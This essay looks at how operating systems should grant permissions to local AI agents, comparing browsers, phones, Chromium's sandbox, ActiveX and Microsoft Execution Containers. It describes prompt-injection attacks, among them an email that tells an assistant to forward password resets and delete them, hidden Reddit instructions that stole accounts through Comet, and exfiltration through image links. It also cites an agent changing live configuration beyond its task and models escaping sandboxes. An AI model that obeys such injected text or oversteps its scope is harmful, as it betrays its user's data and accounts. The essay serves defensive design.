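# Local AI agents as trusted user agents: how a computer should grant permissions to software that acts for a person

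## How a computer decides what a program may do

A local AI agent is a program on a person's own computer that carries out tasks using a language model, a system trained to continue and answer text. The model chooses and calls tools, which are ordinary software for jobs such as searching the mailbox, opening a file, running a command or filling in a web form. A person can ask the agent to tidy a folder, rebook a flight or pay a bill, and it works through the steps with little supervision. To do this, it needs access to that person's data and accounts. It also has to read text written by other people, some of whom may mean harm.

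Every operating system and browser has a permission model, the rules that determine what each program may read, change or send. Today's permission models predate language-model agents, and people disagree about where an agent fits. Some would trust it like a browser or mail client, which routinely handles hostile material while having wide access to private data. Others would confine it as a browser confines a website, or give it its own account with limited, recorded permissions.

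### Desktops, phones and the web

In computer security, a principal is the party to which a system grants authority. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, also calls it "the unit of accountability". Desktops, phones and browsers differ mostly in who or what they treat as the principal.

A desktop operating system generally decides what a program may do by checking which user is running it. When someone logs on to Windows, the system checks the password and creates an access token, an object that records the account's identity, groups and privileges. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, every process that runs for that user has a copy. A game and a tax program therefore have the same rights to the user's documents. This design protects people who share a machine from one another,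 but it assumes that each of them trusts every program they start. The software engineer Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, observes that in practice everyone works under a single account, so the boundary between accounts separates very little. Desktops now make some exceptions, such as requiring the user's explicit consent before a program can record the screen. But Alpert sees no good way to let a program use everything except the password manager, the bank and a few files of credentials.

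In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this kind of access ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens or stays shut depending on who tries it. When a Unix program tries to open a file, it presents no credential for that file, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. The opposing ideal is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this rule limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

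Phones treat the app as the principal. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, the system gives each app its own user ID and process, using Unix's separation of users to separate apps. This creates a sandbox, an enforced boundary around a stated set of resources. By default, an app cannot read another app's data or dial the phone. To access resources outside its sandbox, it must declare named permissions. Android grants the low-risk ones at installation and prompts the user for those it classes as dangerous, many of which give access to private data such as location and contacts. The model protects apps and their data from other apps, but it relies on the contested assumption that a person can judge a request when it appears on the screen.

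The person's consent is also not enough by itself. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule under which the user, the platform and the app's developer must all agree to an action. Users control the files in shared storage, but each app controls the files in its private directory. A phone's owner therefore cannot alone give one app access to another's private data, which limits any program meant to work across apps on the owner's behalf.

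On the web, the principal is the origin, roughly a site's address (strictly, its protocol, host name and port). Browsers isolate content from different origins so that the operator of a malicious site cannot interfere with a benign one (Barth, 2011, *The Web Origin Concept*). Under the main rule, the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read resources from another, although a page may still embed some of them, such as images. Without this rule, one compromised script could expose everything in the user's browser, according to web.dev's *Same-origin policy*. A page's code also runs in a sandbox, with no general access to the disk. The web needs these strict defaults because visiting a page runs a stranger's code without installation or review.

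The web model protects sites from each other and the computer from all of them. This protection depends on the browser being sound, because the browser holds the cookies, saved passwords and open pages of every site. The browser therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The browser is also the standard example of a user agent, software that deals with other parties on a person's behalf and puts that person's interests first.

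Isolating programs from one another makes it harder to move data between them. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of someone who wanted to move photos between two websites and had to download them from one and upload them to the other by hand. On phones and on the web, people do much of this work themselves, and a local agent takes it over.

### The agent loop

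Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt a one-line definition from the developer Simon Willison: an agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software:

1. The person types a request. The agent program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each tool, some facts about the working environment and the request itself.
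2. The program sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example a command to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the program runs the tool.
4. The program appends the tool's output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the person instead of another tool call.

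The model only produces text, and the program around it acts on that text. With each call, Codex resends the conversation history, shortened if it has grown too long. The model therefore receives one long text in which the user's request, the contents of a file and a stranger's email may follow one another. Codex labels each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight it should have. But these labels, like written warnings about hostile text, only guide the model. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies the security instructions in an agent's prompt, so later text can override them.

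Codex works mainly on code. Anthropic's Claude Cowork applies the same kind of loop to office work, on documents in folders that the user chooses. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, can act on much more. Pirch and colleagues list local files, shell commands, email, calendars and web services among the things it can automate. OpenClaw needs the user's credentials for those services. It can start work on a schedule or when a message arrives. It can also install third-party "skills", which are written instructions that sometimes come with their own programs.

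The security guidance for OpenClaw assumes one trusted operator for each installation. For this kind of personal assistant, OpenClaw's developers chose to let the agent run commands by default without approval or a list of allowed programs. This follows the desktop model, which assumes that the person trusts the program and so gives it the same permissions as the person.

An agent is local if it acts on the user's computer, even if its model runs elsewhere. Codex, for example, runs its tools on the user's machine but sends each prompt over the network to an address that the user can configure. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* explains how to connect OpenClaw to a model on the same computer. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) also separates reasoning, which may happen locally or remotely, from the execution of actions. The model's location matters for privacy,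 because the company running a cloud model receives the text of every message and file that the agent reads. The model's location does not change what a tool call can do to the user's files and accounts.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is an attack that gets an agent to follow instructions in text it was meant to read only as data. Willison (2025), who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, in which a database executes text typed into a form as a command. His example is an email addressed to "Simon's assistant" with a request to forward Simon's password-reset messages to the sender and then delete them. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text, and Willison claims that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. The success rate of such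 attacks varies by model and has to be measured. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the attacker tries to trick the model directly into giving an embarrassing or forbidden answer. The victim of prompt injection is usually the person using the agent.

In text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, Eric Lawrence, a browser-security specialist at Microsoft, compares the mixing of instructions and data in language models to an older flaw in ordinary computers, which keep code and data in the same memory. An attacker could overfill a space meant for data and get the processor to run the excess as code. Chip makers later added a feature that marks code and data more clearly. Lawrence says that common language model designs lack a comparable separation and that he does not know whether one is possible.

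A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, security engineers' term for a program with legitimate authority that another party tricks into misusing it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

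The operating system had applied its rule correctly, and nobody had broken in. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to specify which it was using for a given write. He proposes capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and authorize its use. With capabilities, the user could not have directed the compiler to write to the billing file, because he had no token for that file to give it.

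The analogy with agents is close but not exact. Hardy's compiler mixed two sources of authority, while an agent usually gets its authority from one person but mixes two sources of instructions. As at Tymshare, the operating system allows the request because it comes from a program running under the right account.

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to send data out. Even a tool that loads an image from a web address can send out stolen text by including it in the address, and so can a link that the user clicks. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

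The trifecta is a test for data theft and doesn't cover other kinds of harm. If an agent can delete files or move money, hostile text can be enough to make it do serious damage.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose a person tells an agent to find a supplier's invoice in their mail, check it against the contract on their disk, and pay it. An office assistant might do this in ten minutes.

| Step | Access the agent needs | Where hostile text could enter |
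|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice | Search and read the mailbox; open attachments | Any message the search returns, including its subject line and sender name; visible or hidden text in an attached file |
| Check the contract | List folders and read the contract | The contract itself, if the supplier drafted it; any downloaded file that the agent opens on the way |
| Pay | A signed-in session with a bank or payment service; the power to set payee, amount and reference and to confirm | The supplier's payment page; payment details copied from the invoice |
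| Throughout | A connection to the model | Third-party skills and tool descriptions; notes that the agent saved from earlier tasks |

All three parts of the trifecta are present: the mailbox is private, anyone who knows the address can write to it, and a payment sends both money and a line of reference text to someone else. A browser, or a mail tool that can send as well as read, would let more stolen data out.

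In hindsight, the task needs only one message with its attachment, one file and one payment. An agent with the ordinary rights of a desktop program and a signed-in bank session would have access to far more, including the whole mailbox, every document and whatever else the bank allows in that session. Nobody can list exactly what the task needs beforehand, because finding the right message is part of the job. The agent must also take a figure from the mail and enter it at the bank. Phones and browsers keep the two in separate compartments and leave that sort of transfer to the person.

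Hostile text can cause harm here in two ways. A message might contain an injected instruction, such as one to forward last year's contracts to an outside address before paying. Or the invoice might contain no instruction but be a forgery, with the supplier's name and a criminal's account number. The forgery would deceive an agent as it would a clerk, by stating something false. Checking the invoice against the contract exposes the forgery only if the contract gives the supplier's account number or the forger also got the amount wrong.

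## The case for trusting an agent as people trust a browser

Paying a supplier's invoice means first opening a message that a criminal may have written. The program that opens it today is usually a mail client, which can read the whole mailbox and opens whatever arrives. Most people accept this without a second thought, and the case for admitting a local agent as a trusted program starts from that fact.

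Nobody seems to have published the case as one complete argument. Its pieces are scattered across standards documents about browsers, a browser engineer's commentary on a lawsuit, one company's public statements and the documentation of OpenClaw. Together they support this reconstruction:

1. Some program has to read untrusted content for the user.
2. Users already give a few programs, chiefly browsers and mail clients, wide access to private data, and those programs handle hostile input all day.
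3. This is tolerable because the programs are few, their makers harden and update them and answer publicly for their faults, and a dissatisfied user can switch to another.
4. A local agent fills the same role: it reads other people's content and deals with other people on the user's behalf.
5. The computer should therefore admit the agent as a trusted program, and place its restrictions on the content the agent reads and the add-ons it loads.

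### Where the argument comes from

In *The Internet is for End Users*, which the Internet Architecture Board issued in 2020 as RFC 8890, Nottingham defends the browser's special standing by comparing two ways of using an online service. A person can download a program from each service and give it arbitrary access to their system, or they can use a browser, which displays the service's content and runs its code in a sandbox. Without the browser, people would have to trust every website with all the information on their computers. Nottingham admits that a handful of browsers represent a diverse public imperfectly, but he considers this arrangement better than the alternative.

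He also argues that competition gives browser makers a reason to care what users need. Because standards define what a browser does, several organisations can build one, and users can switch between them fairly easily. He contrasts this with the internet of things, where many devices work only with opaque software from their own vendor and no comparable intermediary has caught on.

The comparison applies quite well to agents. If every bank, shop and airline supplied its own assistant, and each needed access to the customer's files and mail, people would again be installing a program from every company they deal with. A single agent that the user chooses looks much more like a browser. Nottingham returns to the contrast in *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, an essay on AI agents.

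The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for the web, and its Technical Architecture Group published a draft on user agents in August 2026. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026) counts generative AI systems that summarise websites, help people navigate them or perform automated actions on the user's behalf as user agents. It also applies the general term "user agent" to mail clients, document viewers, password managers and many operating systems.

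The group's finished note, W3C's *User Agents* (2026), followed in October and narrowed the term to software that interacts with websites, still including AI systems. Mail clients and the rest "can also be thought of as" user agents in other contexts. Under this definition, a local agent is a user agent when it opens the supplier's payment page but, strictly speaking, not when it reads the contract on the disk. The note is not endorsed by W3C or its members.

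Both versions assign a user agent three duties:

- **Protection.** Visiting a page must not by itself let the page change the user's computer. The user agent limits what sites learn about the user and keeps them away from local files unless the user selects one.
- **Honesty.** The user agent explains what is happening in terms the user can understand. If it acts automatically, it makes the actions and their consequences clear. The October note adds that where users cannot readily observe its work, it should show which sources it relied on, what it did and what came of it.
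- **Loyalty.** The user's interests come before those of the software's maker and of everyone else. A user agent also does not obstruct a user who wants to leave for a competitor, for instance by refusing to export passwords or bookmarks.

The W3C texts support treating an agent as a user agent, but neither version specifies how much access an operating system should give a program that accepts these obligations. According to the October note, user agents meet the duty of protection by sandboxing components, using memory-safe programming languages and employing security teams. The hardening that makes browsers tolerable is therefore part of a user agent's duties.

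The claim that browsers are replaceable and answerable is clearest in an earlier editors' draft of the same document. In that draft, W3C's editors attribute browsers' trustworthiness to free competitors, researchers who publicise hostile behaviour, partly open source code and a culture of service among developers. They warn that this culture may not sustain itself, and that a browser needs to lose users quickly if the culture behind it fades.

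The closest published statement of the conclusion is *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on Educated Guesswork by Eric Rescorla, who used to work at Mozilla. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can shop from a customer's own account. Rescorla describes agentic browsing as "just another browser feature" that lets people use the web on their own terms. He accepts that an attacker could hijack such an agent to buy goods or post fake reviews, but he thinks this is no worse than what attackers can already do with a remotely exploitable browser flaw. Nearly every browser release comes with reports of such flaws.

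Perplexity makes the bolder claim that Comet visits a website with the user's own credentials, permissions and rights, and it likens the agent to hired labour, according to AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant*. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes the company's statement that "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user."

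Rescorla and Perplexity both discuss what a browser's agent may do on a website whose operator would rather keep it out. Whether a program should have unrestricted access to its owner's disk is a separate question, and extending their reasoning to it is the least documented part of the argument.

### Two readings of "trusted"

Admitting an agent as a trusted program could mean giving it the user's full authority, including every file, every signed-in session and any command the user could run. In a weaker sense, it could mean letting the agent act as a user agent, which may deal with others on the user's behalf and owes the user protection, honesty and loyalty. In this weaker sense, the agent's makers also divide it internally so that the part exposed to hostile content can do little damage.

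The strong reading is already ordinary practice. Agents in a user's local environment "generally inherit the full privileges of the user", according to *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* (2025). OpenClaw likewise runs commands without approval by default, which its *Security trust model* calls intentional. Its developers close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This is consistent if the agent stands in for its owner, just as people don't consider it a bug in Windows when a con artist persuades someone to delete their own files.

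Yet the same document tells operators to assume that the model can be manipulated, and to design their systems to limit the "blast radius" if it is. It recommends sandboxes and separate hosts for strong boundaries. OpenClaw's developers therefore grant the model the user's authority for convenience, without vouching for it, and leave containment to the person who installs it.

On a desktop, Chrome starts with the same ambient authority as any other program the user runs. Someone who favours the strong reading can fairly ask why this is acceptable for a browser but not for an agent. The answer depends on what the browser's makers do with that authority before a web page arrives.

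### What a browser does with a hostile page

For a long time, browsers did very little to limit the damage from an attack. In 2008, most still used the design that NCSA Mosaic introduced in 1993, in which all the browser's code ran in a single protection domain. Barth, Jackson and Reis explain in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008) that an attacker who found an unpatched flaw in any of that code could often run their own programs with the user's privileges, and so install malware or steal files.

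Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, divided the browser in two:

1. The browser kernel runs with the user's rights. It manages the cookies, saved passwords, downloads and network connections.
2. The rendering engine runs in a sandbox. It parses pages, decodes images and executes scripts. This is complicated work, and it had produced many of the worst flaws.
3. When the rendering engine needs a file or a network connection, it has to ask the kernel through a fixed interface. The kernel checks the request against its own records, such as which files it has allowed that engine to upload.
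4. The rendering engine returns a bitmap, a finished picture of the page, which the kernel copies to the screen.

Barth and his colleagues write that the kernel is "trusted to act as the user", whereas the rendering engine may act only as the web. They apply this rule even to the small icon that a site shows beside its address. The kernel downloads the icon but sends it to the rendering engine for decoding, because image decoders had a poor security record. The engine returns a plain bitmap. The designers assumed that attackers would sometimes take over the rendering engine, so they gave it little power.

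To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues worked out which part of Chromium would have contained each of the 129 vulnerabilities disclosed over the preceding year in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari. Two-thirds (87) would have been in the rendering engine. Of the 54 that allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code, the sandbox would have contained 38, or about 70%. Eleven of the 54 would have been in the kernel, and more sandboxing would not have helped with eight of those. This was a thought experiment on other companies' bugs by people then working for Google, and they concede that counting vulnerabilities is a crude measure. Still, it gives some idea of how much a browser's safety depends on separating the rendering engine from the privileged kernel, and how much it still depends on the kernel being correct.

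The 2008 design had two notable gaps. A hijacked rendering engine could still act as any website, so it could collect the cookies and passwords for all of them. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges, because existing sites depended on them. Under the October W3C note, user agents should now prevent malicious code from reaching other origins as well as the computer.

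*Trust in Apps, Docs, and Messages*, a reply to Nottingham, gives a less flattering account of the browser's history and calls his picture "more aspirational than real". Until about 2010, major sites such as Amazon and Facebook ran over unencrypted connections, so someone on the same network could copy a visitor's cookies and use the site as that visitor. Browser makers did not treat this as their problem, and for even longer they did not count loss of privacy among the threats they defended against. If browsers are tolerable now, it is partly because other people spent years pointing out what browsers failed to protect.

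A browser can be trusted to hold private data while handling hostile content because its makers don't give the part that interprets the content authority over the data. The browser precedent therefore counts against trusting an agent that lacks this separation.

### Macros, ActiveX and mail

Microsoft Office, among other programs, held a trusted position without dividing itself in this way. It would run macros, which are small programs stored inside documents, when the user opened the file and agreed. Criminals have used macros to plant malware since the 1990s, but Microsoft took more than twenty years to block them by default in files from the internet, a delay Sophos criticizes in *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again*.

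Office used to show a warning with an "Enable content" button when a user opened a file from the internet that contained macros. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the replacement, which began rolling out in April 2022. Windows attaches a label called Mark of the Web to files that arrive from the internet, including browser downloads and email attachments. Office blocks macros in a labelled file, and the new warning has no button to override the block. A determined user can still unblock the file through its properties. Macros also run if they are signed by a publisher the user or administrator trusts, or if the file is in a trusted folder.

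This fix depends on knowing where a file came from, and the label recording that is sometimes lost. Files that OneDrive syncs to a computer don't carry it, and neither do files on drives that use FAT32, an older file system. Anyone who tries to restrict what an agent reads based on its source will have the same problem, and it will be worse if the agent has copied a stranger's sentence into its own notes.

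ActiveX is a closer match for the add-ons that agents load. It was Microsoft's technology for software components, called controls, that a web page could install and operate. CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), the report of a meeting of twenty experts, explains that a control ran without a sandbox and could do anything the user could do. The main safeguard was a digital signature, which proved who had made the control and that nobody had altered it since, but not that it was safe.

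The experts worried more about attackers "repurposing" legitimate controls than about deliberately malicious ones. A script on a web page could call a legitimate control in a way the control's author had never anticipated, and the control would run with the user's full rights. This is the confused deputy problem, which Hardy's article had described twelve years earlier. Signatures could make matters worse, because an attacker could offer an old version with a known flaw and rely on the victim's trust in the company that had signed it.

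According to the CERT Coordination Center, deciding whether to trust a control meant judging both malevolence and competence. The same distinction applies to agents. A reputable company's name on an agent is some evidence that the agent isn't malevolent, but much weaker evidence that a stranger's email can't make the agent act against its owner.

Microsoft withdrew ActiveX's privileges in stages. Microsoft's *ActiveX Security* explains that Internet Explorer 7 disabled controls by default and asked the user before running one on a site. Much later, Microsoft turned ActiveX off by default in Office 2024 and Microsoft 365.

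An email could once call an ActiveX control, as a web page could, so each control on a machine gave outsiders another way in. Mail programs now typically don't run JavaScript, and they disable many of the more powerful features of web pages. *Trust in Apps, Docs, and Messages* notes that this severely limits what email can do. The mail client is one of the two main examples in the argument for trusting agents, and people can trust it partly because it does not carry out instructions that strangers send.

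In each of these cases, the fix that lasted took authority away from outside content. The earlier fixes, warnings and signatures, relied on someone's judgment of the sender. This history is a good reason to restrict an agent's content and add-ons, but it does little to justify giving full authority to whatever program reads the content.

It also suggests that an agent's authority is easier to limit before people build on it than after. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* (2025) compares agents with Windows 95, on which any program could do almost anything to any data. Developers built on that freedom, so Microsoft could not remove it without breaking thousands of programs. Microsoft and the antivirus industry fought individual viruses for years, until the company had moved its users to the separate Windows NT line. People who give agents full authority first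 and plan to divide them later should expect the division to break the workflows and skills that have come to depend on that authority.

### Reading and acting with one model

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an agent fills the same role as a browser. A browser displays a page and leaves the person to decide what to do, but an agent also makes that decision. In the simplest design, a single model reads the page, chooses the next action and has access to every tool. This design has the same lack of isolation as a monolithic browser, and an attacker can exploit it with instructions written in English.

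Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies four zones that a secure design would keep apart: the agent's own conversation and memory, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. The vulnerabilities arise when data moves between these zones without adequate controls.

Rescorla's comparison with ordinary browser flaws is the best defence of the strong reading, and he may well be right that a hijacked agent and a hijacked browser can do similar damage. But Educated Guesswork also points out that a working remote exploit is valuable, so an attacker is unlikely to waste it on stealing an iPad through someone's Amazon account. If prompt injection were cheap and easy, such petty theft would be worth the trouble. Agents could then face far more attacks than browsers, even if each attack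 did the same harm.

"Hardened and updated" also means less for an agent than for a browser. When a browser maker learns of a flaw in its image decoder, it can correct the code and send out the fix, but Rescorla writes that nobody entirely knows how to defend against prompt injection. The size of the difference depends on how often such attacks succeed against current agents.

He describes an attack in which researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. Hidden instructions on the page led the agent to hand over the user's Perplexity account and mail from their Gmail. The same-origin policy didn't stop the attack because the agent was signed in to both accounts.

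Rescorla suggests that a browser could give each site a separate model context, so that an injection on one site could not use the user's login at another. He warns that this is very complicated to get right. Separate contexts would not stop an attack from within a site where the agent has to read and act. For example, a hotel owner could plant instructions in a photo on a booking site and steer the agent to that hotel. When the site itself is dishonest, he sees little difference between an injection and a lie about which rooms are available, since people fall for such lies too.

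The weak reading follows the browser's actual solution, but an agent's makers have a harder job than Chromium's. The browser kernel can copy a bitmap to the screen without interpreting it. An agent's privileged part needs information from the message, and a summary in ordinary prose can carry the attacker's instruction along with the facts. Some developers are already trying to split agents up. In Chrome, for example, Google uses a separate model to check each proposed action before it reaches the browser. The browser precedent supports the weak reading and counts against the strong one, but it cannot show that anyone will manage to divide an agent as well as Chromium's engineers divided a browser.

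### Paying the invoice under each reading

On the strong reading, the agent looking for the supplier's invoice can open every document its owner can, and it can use the owner's open bank session. One of the messages it finds might contain an instruction to forward last year's contracts to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, nothing else stops the contracts from being sent, because every request comes from the owner's own accounts.

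On the weak reading, no single part of the agent can do all this. In one possible arrangement, a component with no tools reads the message and returns only the supplier's name, the amount, the account number and the due date. A second component reads the contract under the same limits. Ordinary code compares the two sets of values, and a privileged component that has seen neither document fills in the payment form. The instruction to forward the contracts now reaches a component that cannot open a folder or send a message.

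The duties determine how the agent does the rest of the task. Protection means that reading the mail cannot change anything or send anything out. Honesty means showing the owner where the account number came from before the money moves, and telling the owner if the contract has no number to compare it with. Loyalty rules out choosing a payment service because it pays the agent's maker a commission.

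This arrangement makes the agent less useful. If the supplier legitimately asks for payment in two parts, the request doesn't fit into the four values, and the agent has to ask its owner. The same goes for a credit note, a disputed line item or a change of currency. An office assistant handles these by reading the message and using judgment, but the privileged component must not do that.

The forged invoice remains a problem on both readings, because a criminal's account number is well formed and passes through the narrow channel like any other. A hijacked reading component could also report a false number from a genuine invoice. If the contract includes the right number, the comparison catches both. If it doesn't, under the weak reading the possible loss is still limited to one payment to the wrong account, rather than everything the owner can reach, and the owner gets a chance to stop it.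 Browsers offer no precedent for solving this remaining problem, because they have always left the person to decide whether to believe the page.

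## The case for treating an agent as untrusted code in a sandbox

Chromium's engineers assumed that an attacker would sometimes control the browser's rendering engine. People who would put an agent in a sandbox assume the same about the whole agent. Anything the model reads can change what it does next, so they don't treat the model's decisions as security checks. The limits have to come from software that doesn't take instructions from what the model reads.

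Microsoft's October 2026 announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." On this view, a developer or organisation sets the boundary, and something independent of the agent enforces it.

Microsoft's example is a coding agent that a developer asks to update a website. The agent has to read and edit the site's source code and run the tools that build and test it. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to learn how the site is deployed, but it should not change that configuration. The agent might try to change it anyway because that seems the fastest way to finish, and break the live site. If the boundary works, it blocks the change whether the attempt comes from the model, a plug-in or generated code.

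This example involves no attacker. According to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the agent's choice can be reasonable from its own point of view and still go beyond what the developer meant to allow. The argument for a sandbox therefore doesn't depend entirely on prompt injection. A model that recognised every injected instruction could still misjudge the scope of its task, and an outside check on the file would catch that mistake too.

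With a sandbox, people also don't have to judge whether an agent is malicious or incompetent, which they are badly placed to do, in order to protect what is outside the sandbox. The CERT workshop raised the same two questions about ActiveX controls.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft released Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) as a preview in June 2026 and made it generally available on Windows 11 on October 7. MXC is an open-source layer that developers build into their agents, and it also runs on Linux and macOS. They can use it to contain a single tool, a plug-in, code the model writes or the entire agent.

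The developer declares a policy, and MXC enforces it using a suitable container. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) describes three kinds of rule. File rules list which paths the contained program may read, which it may also write to, and which it may not access. Network rules typically block everything except named destinations. Interface rules cover the clipboard, the display and interaction with other windows.

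Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, read the source code of the June preview. With the default kind of container on Windows, it worked roughly like this:

1. The program hosting the agent writes a request containing a command and the policy for running it.
2. MXC selects a container and translates the policy into the controls that this container supports.
3. Windows gives the container its own security identity, which starts with almost no access.
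4. MXC grants that identity the listed files and, if the policy restricts network hosts, adds firewall rules that apply only to it.
5. MXC creates the process in a suspended state, attaches the remaining limits, and only then lets it run. The command never executes an instruction without them.

The separate identity removes the ambient authority. A contained command runs as its own principal instead of as the user, much like an app on Android. It also gets a fresh set of environment variables, which are settings that a program normally inherits from whatever started it. Alpert had worried about this inheritance because developers often leave the keys to their online services in those variables.

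Microsoft stresses that the policy stays outside the workload's control, so an agent cannot grant itself more access. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the developer puts inside the container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session, while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. This agent program keeps the user's authority and also requests the containers, so it belongs to the trusted computing base. If it built a policy from a folder name that the model suggested, for instance, hostile text in the model's input could give the contained code access to more files.

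Containing the entire agent avoids this problem, but some other program must then start the agent and set its policy. In a company, the IT department could manage this. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reports that administrators will "soon" be able to manage these containers through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing devices, and control how Windows evaluates an agent's requests for containers. A person at home mostly depends on the agent's developer to write a sensible policy.

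On the project's page, Microsoft warned that some of the policies generated in the preview were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. The page also listed forbidden paths and filtering network traffic by host as not yet supported on Windows, although the source code that Holmwood read already contained firewall rules for host filtering. Spcnet.it describes both controls as part of the October release. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) cautions that general availability is not a security certification and that the same rule may behave differently across containers and operating systems. It advises developers to test the exact combination they plan to use.

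Several agents already support MXC, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw, and Millward lists Anthropic's Claude Code among those expected to follow. Before MXC, Codex used the sandboxes built into macOS and Linux, and Claude Cowork ran inside a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, according to Holmwood. MXC's main contribution is to give developers a common way to request a boundary, with the operating system's maker responsible for much of the enforcement.

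### Processes, virtual machines and cloud PCs

A sandbox is only as strong as the software that enforces it. Programs on one computer normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices. Process isolation relies on the kernel to apply the rules, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw may be able to escape the sandbox.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, a smaller layer of software that divides the hardware between machines. In *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, Sekaran and Selajev distinguish ordinary containers, which share the host's kernel, from their company's micro-virtual machines, which don't. A micro-virtual machine is stripped down and uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine. A cloud PC runs the agent on another computer.

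| Isolation | What stands between the agent and the user's system | Cost | Release status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Rules enforced by the shared Windows kernel | Lightweight and fast to start | Preview in June 2026; general release in October |
| Linux container on Windows | A container inside the small virtual machine that Windows uses to run Linux | Suits tools written for Linux | Planned for MXC in June; available by October |
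| Micro-virtual machine | A separate kernel and a hypervisor | More overhead than a process, less than a full virtual machine | Planned in June; still experimental in October |
| Cloud PC | A separate machine in a data centre | A remote service to run, and any local files have to be copied to it | Windows 365 for Agents on general release by June; control through MXC still to come |

The June statuses come from Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). In October, CodeReport Global and Spcnet.it still described the micro-virtual machines as experimental. Microsoft had released its underlying Linux containers at the end of September (Pogorelec, *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*, 2026). MXC can also run an agent in a separate Windows session under its own account.

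Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents, which need to respond quickly while a developer works. It considers micro-virtual machines better for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted outside code, partly because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. An agent that reads a person's mail and contracts handles sensitive data, so by Microsoft's guidance a micro-virtual machine would suit it better. However, micro-virtual machine isolation was still experimental when process isolation became generally available.

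Even process isolation can be awkward in practice. When the preview ran on a version of Windows without the newer sandboxing interface, it fell back on editing the permissions of the user's actual files to give the container access. It then had to reverse those edits, including after a crash. Holmwood remarks that this is a lot of machinery to stop a fallback from leaving traces on the computer.

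A cloud PC gives the clearest separation. If an attacker takes over the agent, the company can discard the machine it was running on. But the agent is then no longer local, and it can work on a file from the user's computer only after someone sends it a copy. None of these sandboxes restricts access that a person deliberately gives the agent. An agent on a cloud PC with a signed-in mailbox can send mail from it as easily as one on a laptop.

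### An agent inside a browser tab

Instead of building a new sandbox, a developer can use the web browser, which nearly every computer already has. Paul Kinlan, who works on the web platform at Google, proposed this in *The browser is the sandbox* (2026). Browsers have been running strangers' code for some thirty years. To find out whether their protections were good enough for an agent, Kinlan built Co-do, an AI file manager that runs as an ordinary web page. The user chooses a folder, connects the page to a model, and uses a chat window to ask for work on the files.

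This is the website comparison taken literally, because the agent is a website. Three browser features confine it:

- **The chosen folder.** The browser shows its own file picker, and the page receives access only to the folder that the user selects. It cannot move up to the parent folder or across to a neighbouring one.
- **A content security policy.** This is a list that the site's server sends with the page, telling the browser which addresses the page may contact. Co-do needs to reach the model's provider. If the model produces an image link to an attacker's server, the browser can block the request, which closes one of the leaks that Willison described.
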